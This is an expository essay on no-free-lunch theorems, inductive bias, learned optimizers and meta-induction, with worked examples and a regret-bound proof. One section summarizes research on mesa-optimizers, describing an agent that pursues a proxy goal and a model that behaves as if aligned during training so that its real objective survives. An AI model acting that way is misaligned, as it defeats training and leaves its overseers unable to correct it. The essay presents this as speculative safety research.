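# No-free-lunch theorems, meta-induction and general-purpose learned optimizers

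## Search, learning and optimizers that are themselves learned

Optimization is the search for the option that scores best on some measure. Machine learning uses it to make programs improve with data. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, which date from the 1990s and are due mainly to David Wolpert, no method of searching or learning beats any other when every logically possible problem counts equally. Yet engineers use a handful of methods for almost everything. If no method is best on all problems, in what sense can a general-purpose optimizer exist? And could training produce one that nobody wrote? Both answers depend on the assumptions built into a method about the problems it will meet.

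### The basic terms

An **objective function** gives every option a score. For a delivery firm planning its rounds, the score might be the total distance driven, where lower is better. When training neural networks, the score is usually a measure of error called the loss.

**Black-box search** is search in which the only way to learn about the objective function is to try an option and see its score. A baker who varies the oven temperature and baking time and tastes each loaf is doing black-box search, since there is no formula for calculating the taste from the settings. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also uses the slope of the loss, which indicates which small change would reduce the loss before that change is made.

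**Learning from examples** means using a sample of cases with known answers to form a rule that also covers other cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight possible kinds. The learner sees some of them labeled "tasty" or "not tasty" and returns a rule that labels all eight.

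**Generalization** is success on cases outside the sample. If the learner has seen six of the eight bowls, it is tested on the other two. A table of the six known answers would be perfect on those six and useless on the other two. There are four ways to label those two bowls, and the six known labels fit all four equally well.

A **prior** is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the possible hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose an urn holds white and black balls in unknown proportion, and 90 of 100 draws (with each ball put back) are white. A learner that began by treating every proportion as equally likely now assigns a probability of (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.89, to the next ball being white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* derives this formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession. A learner that began certain that the urn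 was half white would still assign 0.5, even after a million draws.

**Inductive bias** is a broader notion than a prior. Gordon and desJardins start from computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Preferring a straight line to a wavy curve when both pass through all the points is an inductive bias. A prior expresses such a preference as probabilities, but often the preference is left implicit. For example, a program that can only draw straight lines has a strong bias but contains no probabilities.

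### Two ways to continue 1, 2, 4

Two learners can see the same numbers, 1, 2, 4, and predict different next numbers. A learner that looks for a constant ratio doubles the 4 and predicts 8. A learner that fits the polynomial of lowest degree finds (n² − n + 2)/2 for the nth number and predicts 7. Both rules fit the data exactly, so the difference in predictions comes entirely from the learners.

Any other answer also follows from a rule. The formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) agrees with doubling at the first three places for every k, because one of the factors is zero at each of them. At the fourth place it gives 8 + 6k, which can equal any number if k is chosen to suit.

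More data may not settle the disagreement. Suppose the fourth number is 8. This rules out the quadratic, but the polynomial learner refits with a cubic and predicts 15 for the fifth number, while the doubling learner predicts 16. Both learners fit the first four numbers perfectly.

Simplicity may be a reason to prefer doubling, but how simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green when observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If we infer that all emeralds are like the observed ones, we expect emeralds observed after that date to be green if we describe them as "green", and blue if we describe them as "grue". Most people find "grue" contrived because its definition mentions a date, but a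 speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume held that such an inference rests on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and he saw only two ways to argue for that principle. Pure reasoning fails because one can conceive without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Reasoning from experience fails because it already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that no chain of reasoning supports induction, which he attributed to custom or habit, but he did not want people to give it up. The no-free-lunch theorems and the results on meta-induction both bear on this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the no-free-lunch theorems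 can be read as versions of the first half of Hume's argument, because they show that every learner does badly in some possible situations. The results on meta-induction, which combines predictors according to their track records, try to avoid the dilemma by setting a weaker standard. By that standard, a method may be worth using if it does about as well as the best method available, even when nobody can show that any of them will succeed.

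The consequence for machine learning practice is milder than Hume's conclusion about induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that any mechanical procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have a built-in inductive bias. But they point out that many standard methods also take a model as input, meaning the class of candidate rules that the user thinks worth considering. The method of least squares, for example, can fit a line or a cubic, depending on which the user specifies. The procedure is general, and the user supplies the assumption for each problem.

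### What "general-purpose" can mean

A method that leaves its assumptions to the user is general only in a fairly weak sense. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more demanding definition. A general-purpose search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every possible problem. The route-finding algorithm A* is a small example. It takes the start and destination as inputs, so the same program can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle or between any other two points on the map. The essay calls such a process "retargetable".

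A* also shows that a search method's assumptions can restrict the environment more than the goal. To avoid examining every road, the program can favour places that are closer to the destination in a straight line. That rule of thumb works for most pairs of cities, so it hardly restricts the goals the program can serve. But in a maze it can lead into dead ends, and it is useless for moderating an online debate (one of johnswentworth's own examples). This kind of generality covers a range of goals in a world with some stable structure, which is far short of all logically possible problems. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known AI researchers, have publicly disagreed about how much breadth that allows.

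### Two things called a learned optimizer

The phrase "learned optimizer" has two meanings, and they come from research communities with different worries.

In the first, a learned optimizer is a tool for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps: θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − Δθₙ, where θₙ stands for the parameters at step n and Δθₙ for the change. Something has to turn information about the current error into that change, and normally it is a rule that people wrote. The best known is Adam, published by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients. A *trained optimizer* puts a rule found by training in place of the hand-written one. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a standard design.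 For each parameter, a small neural network receives features such as the gradient and its recent average, and returns a direction d and a magnitude m. The change is then

Δθ = λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂m),

with both constants usually fixed at 0.001. An outer round of training, called meta-training, tunes the small network's own weights so as to lower the total loss along whole training runs, averaged over a collection of practice tasks.

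The choice of meta-training tasks is one source of inductive bias, so one would expect a learned rule to fail on tasks unlike them. Older learned optimizers often did, but recent ones generalize further. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained a rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks of classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. When they used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger, it was competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam. They call this a "free lunch", meaning performance at large scale without meta-training at large scale, which is a different sense from the one in the theorems. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a rule that was meta-trained on runs of only 160 steps and still worked over 100,000 steps on held-out language tasks. Even so, Huang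 and colleagues report that hand-designed rules still dominate in practice.

The second meaning is used in AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either. Training searches through a vast number of possible networks for one that makes few errors, but the network it finds classifies images without doing any search of its own.

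A network could, however, run a search of its own. It might predict the outcomes of several plans and choose the one whose outcome scores best. If training comes up with such a network, there are two optimizers in the story. Hubinger and colleagues name them and their criteria as follows:

- The *base optimizer* is the training process, typically gradient descent, which searches through possible models. It selects them by the *base objective*, for instance the reward in a game.
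- The *mesa-optimizer* is the trained model, if that model is itself an optimizer. It selects its outputs or plans by the *mesa-objective*.

They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta": a meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer one level below it.

A trained optimizer in the first sense need not be a mesa-optimizer. The small network in Celo2 turns gradient features into a step. Nothing in its design has it compare possible steps, and whoever is training the larger model supplies the loss to be reduced. Celo2's makers also intended to produce an optimizer, whereas a mesa-optimizer could emerge from training for any task on which internal search helps, whether or not anyone intended it. RL², a 2016 project, is one of the cases in between. Its researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and claimed that the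 network was itself doing reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues single out RL² and judged work of this sort the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

johnswentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs, whereas the 2019 definition of an optimizer depends on the internal process, so a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the LessWrong essay, observed that inverting a matrix to solve a least-squares problem might count as search under the essay's definition, although the calculation considers no alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer". This, along with the difficulty of interpreting a neural network's workings, makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one.

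### Why a gap between the two objectives matters

Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion led to good scores during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training record equally well, just as doubling and the quadratic both fit 1, 2, 4. The agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. If it had failed to learn to navigate, it would wander around and its makers would probably notice. Here it competently pursues a different goal, and after training the base objective no longer influences what it does.

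Hubinger and colleagues also compare this to biological evolution, though only as a loose analogy. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced human brains, which can plan and search for ways to achieve their own aims. People who decide not to have children are using those brains to act against the criterion that shaped them.

The possibility that most worried Hubinger et al. (2019) is a model that understands its situation well enough to behave in training as though it shared the base objective, so that training doesn't change its real objective. Whether training favours internal search is a separate question, and they described their whole analysis as speculative.

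## How the no-free-lunch theorems work

Wolpert proved no-free-lunch theorems for learning a rule from labeled examples and for searching for the best option. The search theorem came later, but it is easier to start with because a small case fits in a table.

### The search theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set X of options, a finite set Y of possible scores and an objective function f from X to Y. A search method tries one option, gets its score, uses all the options and scores so far to pick the next, and never tries the same option twice. Performance can be measured by anything that depends only on the sequence of scores found. This includes the best score after ten tries and the number of tries needed to reach the maximum, but not running time.

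The theorem is that for any two search methods a and b, any number of tries m, and any sequence of scores y,

Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all functions from X to Y. If every function is equally likely, then, the two methods have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. It follows that they have the same average performance on every measure of this kind. Hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring option, is no better at finding a maximum than a method that keeps moving to the worst.

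If three options, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. One method always tries A, B and C in that order. An adaptive method starts with B, tries A next if B scored 1 or C if B scored 0, and finishes with the remaining option.

| True scores of A, B, C | Scores found in fixed order | Scores found adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
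| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last column holds the same eight sequences as the middle one, in a different order. Each method finds a 1 on its first try for four of the functions, on its second try for two, on its third for one, and never for the remaining one.

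A cleverer rule would not change this. Anyone who knows the method and the full sequence of scores can work out the function. The method fixes the first option, so the first score must be that option's score. That score determines the second option, and so on. Two different functions therefore cannot produce the same full sequence. Since there are eight functions and eight possible sequences, each sequence occurs exactly once. The same counting works for any finite X and Y. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic methods, so it has the same average.

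There is another way to see it, which explains why adapting is useless here. Picking one of the eight functions at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for each option. If A and B have both scored 1, two functions are left, and C scores 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The values already seen say nothing about the values not yet seen, so it cannot matter what a method does with them. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides, puts this in one line. Let h(y) be the probability that an option has score y, the same for every option and independent of the others. Then the probability that the next score is y is

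Σ h(y) · P(the method tries x next) = h(y),

where the sum runs over the untried options x, because the probabilities of the possible next choices add up to one. Wolpert and Macready's own proof is longer, but it works by the same idea, one try at a time.

The ban on repeats limits which methods the theorem covers. A method that keeps no record of its tries may test the same option twice and waste a turn, so on average over all functions it does worse than one that keeps a record. Many programs in use revisit options, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem's conditions then fail. Wolpert and Macready avoid this problem by counting only distinct tries.

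Two methods with equal average performance aren't necessarily interchangeable. Wolpert and Macready construct an example with three options and three possible scores. Under the performance measure they choose, one method beats a second by a wide margin on some function, while the second never wins by that much. The second method makes up the difference with smaller wins on other functions. Someone who mainly fears a very bad result could reasonably care which method to use.

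### The theorem for learning

The learning version concerns predictions about cases the learner has not seen. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) stated that positive performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of negative performance in others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a small example. Every morning for three days, someone gets a bowl of oatmeal and predicts whether it will be tasty, based only on how the oatmeal was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of the seven possible records (the empty record before the first day, two after one day, and four after two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Each method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one.

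The reason is that on any day, whatever the method predicts, one outcome makes it right and the other makes it wrong. The eight histories therefore match the eight possible patterns of right and wrong, one to one. So a method that expects each day to be like the last has errors of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the same numbers of histories as a method that expects the opposite, or one that always predicts "tasty". If all the histories are equally likely, each method's expected error is 1/2.

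The corresponding theorem for learning from labeled examples assumes that there are finitely many possible cases and two possible labels, and that every way of labeling the cases is equally likely. Every learner then has an expected error of 1/2 on the cases missing from its sample, however large the sample. The result also holds for noisy labels, where each case has its own probability of receiving a given label, if the average treats every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

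The result depends on testing the learner only on cases missing from its sample. Learning theorists usually measure error on a fresh case drawn from the same source as the sample, which may be one the learner has already seen. Wolpert used off-training-set error, which excludes such cases. In the example of the eight kinds of bowl, six are already labeled. If the test covers all eight, a learner that stores the six labels and guesses the other two has an average error of 1/8, while one that ignores the sample and guesses throughout has an average error of 1/2. The first learner does better under a uniform average, but only because it remembers the six labels. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) defends his measure as a way to separate recall from generalization, and calls it neither right nor wrong. His earlier paper with the same aim, *On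 the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between reproducing the training set and doing well outside it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less convinced that off-training-set error is the more natural measure. When labels are noisy, a learner still has more to learn about the cases it has seen. In large problems, though, the choice of measure makes almost no difference, so the theorem can't be dismissed as an artifact of how error is measured. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible cases. If all are equally likely to be drawn, excluding a training sample of under a million changes the expected error by less than about one part in a million.

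The loss function matters more. The error above counts a prediction as right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems need not carry over to other measures. Suppose a learner gives a probability that the oatmeal will be tasty, and its loss is the distance between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Forecasting 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.5. Forecasting 1 gives a loss of 0 or 1, which also averages 0.5 when all histories are equally likely. If the loss is the squared distance instead, forecasting 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.25, while forecasting 1 still averages 0.5. A learner that always forecasts 0.5 then has a lower average loss than one that always forecasts 1, which is a free lunch even though the better learner has learned nothing from the data. Wolpert's general theorem excludes such cases by requiring a "homogeneous" loss, meaning that every possible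 guess has the same spread of losses across the possible true answers.

### When the averages are equal

Wolpert and Macready's theorem averages over all functions, but the result also holds for some smaller sets. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that, when every function in a set F counts equally in the average, all search methods perform equally on every measure if and only if F is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores of any function in F among the options gives a function that is also in F.

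The three functions that give a 1 to exactly one of A, B and C form a set that is closed under shuffling, and every method needs two tries on average to find the 1. Removing the function that gives C the 1 leaves a set that is not closed, because a shuffle could move the 1 to C. On the two remaining functions, a method that tries A and then B needs 1.5 tries on average, and a method that starts with C needs 2.5.

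In the closed set, a score carries some information. If A scores 0, the chance that B scores 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the chance for C rises by the same amount, so there is still no reason to prefer one to the other. According to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), the key to the result is that even a searcher who knows how many of the untried options have each score has no idea which ones they are. If n of N options are good enough, and every arrangement of them is equally likely, any method needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average to find one. Finding the single best option among a million therefore takes about half a million tries on average.

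When some functions are more likely than others, the averages are equal on every measure if and only if the distribution is block uniform, as Igel and Toussaint (2004) proved in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. A block contains all the functions that give each score to the same number of options. Functions within a block must be equally likely, but the blocks may have any weights. With A, B and C there are four blocks, for functions with zero, one, two or three 1s.

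Suppose a weighted coin gives each option a score of 1 with probability 0.9. The eight functions are now far from equally likely, but functions with the same number of 1s still have equal probability. Each of the three functions with two 1s, for example, has probability 0.081. The distribution is therefore block uniform. Every method does well because each option is likely to score 1, but no method does better than another. A free lunch requires a distribution that favours some arrangements of the same scores over others, not just an uneven one.

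If rearranging a function's scores among the points changes its probability, some performance measure will rank one search method above another. Suppose a 1 at A alone is more likely than a 1 at C alone. Searching in the order A, B, C produces the scores 1, 0, 0 exactly when only A has a 1, while the order C, B, A produces them exactly when only C does. The first method will therefore do better on average under a measure that gives one point for the sequence 1, 0, 0 and none for any other. Igel and Toussaint's proof generalizes this argument.

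Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) gives a formula for counting them. With three options and two scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed under permutation. With eight options and two scores, the fraction is about 10⁻⁷⁴. A randomly chosen probability distribution over functions has zero probability of being block uniform.

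These counts alone offer only weak reassurance, because nobody chooses real problems by picking a set of functions at random, and the few closed sets might be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry themselves and answer it with a better argument than the counting. In most real problems some options are neighbours, and an option's score limits what its neighbours can score. If changing the baker's oven temperature by one degree never turns the best possible loaf into the worst, then the set of functions the baker might face is not closed, because some shuffle of the scores would put the best loaf right next to the worst. A cap on the number of local minima (options that beat all their neighbours when low scores are good) also prevents the set from being closed, provided the cap is below the largest number that a shuffle could create.

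Breaking the condition guarantees only that some measure separates some pair of methods. The difference may be small, and the measure may be one nobody cares about. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer". Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) add in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that if only one measure counts, methods may perform equally even on sets that are not closed. For example, suppose it is equally likely that A and B score 1 and C scores 0, or that A and B score 0 and C scores 1. If only the first score counts, every method averages 1/2. If the better of two scores counts, trying A and then C always finds a 1, while trying A and then B finds one only half the time.

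Wolpert and Macready describe all this as a matter of fit. The probability that method a finds the scores y in m tries is

P(y | m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, a) · P(f),

again summed over all functions. The first factor depends on the method and the second on the problems. A method does well when it succeeds on the functions that are likely to come up. Research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) has, on this view, spent years fitting methods to the instances its researchers care about. Wolpert and Macready also warn against reading much into a comparison on a few sample problems. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, takes up the question of when the theorem's average stops reflecting what benchmarks report, using two-valued problems small enough to enumerate completely.

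### Is the uniform average an assumption about the world?

If all labelings were equally likely, nobody could learn anything about unseen labels from the ones they had seen. In the urn example, 90 of 100 draws were white. A learner who initially treats every *sequence* of draws as equally likely, instead of every proportion of white balls, still gives the next draw a 0.5 probability of being white, because half the sequences that start with those 100 draws continue with white. George Boole made much the same observation in 1854.

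In their 1995 reply to Schaffer, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao and colleagues accept the conservation law as true, but argue that adding up performance without weighting each situation by its likelihood makes sense only in a uniformly random universe. On this reading, the theorem seems to show little more than that all learners do equally badly when there is nothing to learn.

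Wolpert regards this as a misreading. He uses the average as a mathematical tool for finding out what one can guarantee without assumptions, not as a claim that the world is uniformly random, and he has always granted that some algorithms do better than others in practice. He adds that saying the real distribution is uneven doesn't help unless one also says how it is uneven, because different uneven distributions favour different learners, as the weighted coin shows. He also has a theorem that averages over the distributions themselves.

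Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's critics conceded too much by agreeing to look for the true distribution. They ask what a probability distribution over all possible learning situations would represent. It might represent degrees of belief, but philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that a uniform distribution is the one objectively correct expression of ignorance. It might describe physical chances, but then someone should explain what process generates learning situations with those chances. Wolpert's claim that learners are equivalent on average needs the uniform weighting, so they argue that he has to justify it.

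Their case seems stronger on this point. A uniform average is a fair way to show that no learner has an unconditional guarantee, but a poor basis for calling all learners equally good, because "on average" has no meaning until somebody chooses the weights.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers a case between a uniform distribution and one known in detail. It assumes only that the distribution's Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, stays below some bound. This rules out the uniform distribution, so the original theorem no longer applies. A weaker version still does, with limits on learning that hold for training sets whose size meets a condition.

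### What remains without the uniform average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a replacement that needs no distribution over situations. They call a learner *data-only* if its conclusion depends only on the data. They hold that no data-only learner is universal, meaning that each one does badly in some situation where another data-only learner does well.

This follows from the original theorem. If a learner's error averages 1/2 over all situations, it must be at least 1/2 in one of them. A learner that always returns the correct labeling for that situation, whatever the data, makes no errors there. Nobody would use such a learner, but it proves that success in that situation was possible. A standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a version that uses the ordinary measure of error. If the sample covers no more than half the possible cases, every learner faces some situation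 in which its expected error is at least 1/4, while another learner's is zero.

Similar results hold for predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what it predicts, even though some other predictor gets every digit right. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, collects results of this type and adds that failure is much more common than success, where success means being right about every digit from some point on. After any given beginning, only one continuation matches all of the predictor's forecasts. The possible beginnings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a predictor succeeds on a countable set of sequences. The set of sequences on which it fails is uncountable, which is a larger kind of infinity.

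The replacement claim differs in substance from "all learners are equal." In some of Belot's settings, some predictors are better than others but none is best, because for every predictor there is another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in other places too.

### Why learning theory survives

Learning theory contains guarantees that look as if they should contradict all this. The most familiar concerns *empirical risk minimization*, which means choosing, from a fixed class of rules, the one with the fewest errors on the sample. If the class F has |F| rules and the sample has n examples, drawn independently from the same source, the expected error on a fresh case exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

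√(log |F| / 2n).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019. The guarantee holds whatever the source. Choosing the rule with the *most* errors on the sample instead comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. Yet under the uniform average, both methods have an error of 1/2 on unseen cases, which seems to contradict these results.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the puzzle by looking at the class of rules. Suppose there are a million kinds of bowl, a fair coin decides the label of each, and 1,000 rules are fixed beforehand. Every rule will mislabel about half the bowls. Typically, the best will be wrong about 49.8 percent of the time and the worst about 50.2 percent. Empirical risk minimization does get close to the best rule, as guaranteed, but that rule is barely better than guessing. When the class contains a good rule, getting close to the best one means predicting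 well, and the two methods perform very differently.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because it compares a method only with the rules in its class, while the theorem compares learners across all situations, including the huge number in which the class contains no useful rule.

### Data-only and model-dependent learners

This is why Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish data-only learners, which are functions of the sample S alone, from model-dependent learners, which are functions of both S and a model F that the user supplies. Model-dependent learners include empirical risk minimization, which needs a class of rules before it can produce an output, and Bayesian learning, which needs a prior. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar case in the sample, is most naturally seen as data-only once the measure of similarity is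 fixed.

A learning procedure that takes both a model and data becomes a data-only learner once the user chooses the model, and the no-free-lunch results then apply to it in full. They do not apply in the same way to the procedure itself, because when it fails with one model, it might still succeed with another in the same situation. Such a procedure should be judged by whether it does about as well as its model allows. Empirical risk minimization meets this standard and its opposite does not, so the two are not equally justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the same about cross-validation and its reverse.

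The user can introduce an assumption all at once or gradually. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) contrasts Bayesians, who state an inductive bias at the start, in the prior, with frequentists, who supply it along the way by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. A Bayesian who tries to avoid an inductive bias by giving every possible function the same probability learns nothing about unseen cases.

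A sceptic who doubts that a learner's past success is any reason to trust it will still ask why anyone should trust the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that they have no general reply. If past experience supports the model, that support is itself an inductive inference, and its assumptions need justifying too. They also concede that the guarantees require more than a good model, because the examples must come independently from one unchanging source, which is also an assumption about the world.

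Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the question has changed for the better. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference may need some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. If each inference has its own assumption, the sceptic can no longer undermine them all by attacking a single principle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the resulting chain of justifications less troubling than Hume's circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not sure he is right, but they point out that scientists do argue about specific assumptions. A person can investigate whether smell has any bearing on taste, for example, but it is hard to see how anyone could investigate whether nature is uniform.

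The distinction doesn't show that any model is true, or even probably useful, so a Humean sceptic can still ask why we should trust one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves conclude that justifying a learner's conclusions outright comes down to the problem of induction. But the distinction does refute the narrower claim that machine learning theory gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

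Even that defence depends on separating the method from the model, which is hard to do for neural networks. If the model is the set of all networks with a given architecture, choosing it rules out very little, because such a set typically contains a close approximation to almost any continuous function. Many different parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and which of them the network ends up with depends on the training algorithm. Part of the assumption that makes learning possible is therefore built into gradient descent, without the user having stated it.

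## Combining predictors by their track record

Someone who doesn't know which assumptions suit a problem may still have several forecasting methods, each with its own assumptions. *Meta-induction* combines their forecasts and gives more weight to the methods that have predicted well so far. Whatever events occur, its total loss stays close to that of the best method in the set, but it cannot predict well if all the methods are bad.

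The idea grew out of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt in the 1930s to answer Hume. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. His rule was to predict that an observed frequency will continue. This works in the long run if the frequency settles down, and he thought no method could succeed if it doesn't. He was wrong about the second case. In the sequence made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the proportion of 1s swings between about a third and two thirds forever, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every digit. Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice a successful rival's record and rely on it, but he never worked out how. According to Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz made this reply precise by separating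 object-induction, which extends patterns in events, from meta-induction, which extends the success of methods.

### From copying the leader to sharing out the weight

Machine learning researchers study meta-induction under the name "prediction with expert advice". In each round, K methods forecast the next event, which will be 0 or 1, by giving a number between 0 and 1. The meta-inductive rule uses these forecasts to make its own. Then the event occurs and every forecast incurs a loss, for example its distance from the event. The rule's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the method with the lowest total loss so far. The events can come from any source, including an adversary who knows the rule.

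The obvious rule is to copy whichever method has the lowest total loss so far. Suppose one method always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 0, and the copier follows "always 1" when they are level. If the events alternate, the copier is always one step behind:

| Round | Method copied | Event | Total loss of "always 1" | Total loss of "always 0" | Total loss of copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
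| 1 | "always 1" (level) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "always 0" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | "always 1" (level) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | "always 0" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After 100 rounds the copier has been wrong 100 times and each of the constant methods 50 times.

A cleverer way of choosing whom to copy would not help. If a rule must answer 0 or 1 and leaves nothing to chance, an adversary can make the opposite happen every time, while one of the two constant methods is bound to be right in at least half the rounds. The way out is to forecast something in between. The standard rule does so as follows:

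1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. Collect the methods' forecasts and announce their weighted average.
3. When the event occurs, work out each method's loss ℓ.
4. Multiply each method's weight by exp(−ηℓ) and go back to step 2.

A method with a total loss of L therefore has a weight of exp(−ηL). The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. If η is 0.4, a method one unit of loss behind another has about two thirds of its weight, and a method ten units behind has less than a fiftieth.

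On the same alternating sequence, with 100 rounds and η = 0.235, the two methods have equal weight in odd rounds, so the forecast and the loss are both 0.5. In even rounds "always 0" is one unit ahead, so the forecast is 0.44, the event is 1 and the loss is 0.56. The total loss is 52.9, compared with 50 for each method and 100 for the copier. A change of leader now shifts the forecast only slightly, so an adversary gains little by forcing one.

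### The regret bound

The proof follows the sum of the weights. Call it W. It starts at W₀ = K. Let L be the total loss of the combined forecast after n rounds and L* that of the best method. The sum cannot be smaller than the best method's own weight, exp(−ηL*), so

ln(Wₙ/W₀) ≥ −ηL* − ln K.

The sum must also shrink whenever the combined forecast does badly. In one round it changes by a factor of Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ), where pᵢ is method i's share of the total weight and ℓᵢ its loss. For losses between 0 and 1, a result known as Hoeffding's lemma gives

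ln Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ) ≤ −η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8.

The proof treats the left side as a function of η, which equals 0 at η = 0 and has slope −Σ pᵢℓᵢ there. Its second derivative is a variance of the losses, which is at most 1/4 because the losses lie between 0 and 1. The function therefore exceeds its tangent at η = 0 by at most (1/4)(η²/2) = η²/8.

The last ingredient is convexity. A loss function is convex if the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses, which holds for both the distance and the squared distance. The combined forecast's loss is then at most Σ pᵢℓᵢ. Adding up n rounds gives

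ln(Wₙ/W₀) ≤ −ηL + nη²/8,

and putting the two inequalities together gives

L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + nη/8.

With a small η the rule is slow to drop bad methods, which makes the first term large. With a large η it overreacts to single rounds, which makes the second term large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / n), and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ √(n ln K / 2).

For ten methods, the bound on total regret is about 10.7 after 100 rounds and 107 after 10,000. The total grows, but the bound per round falls from 0.107 to 0.011. Increasing the pool from ten methods to 1,000 raises the bound only by a factor of √3, because ln 1,000 is three times ln 10.

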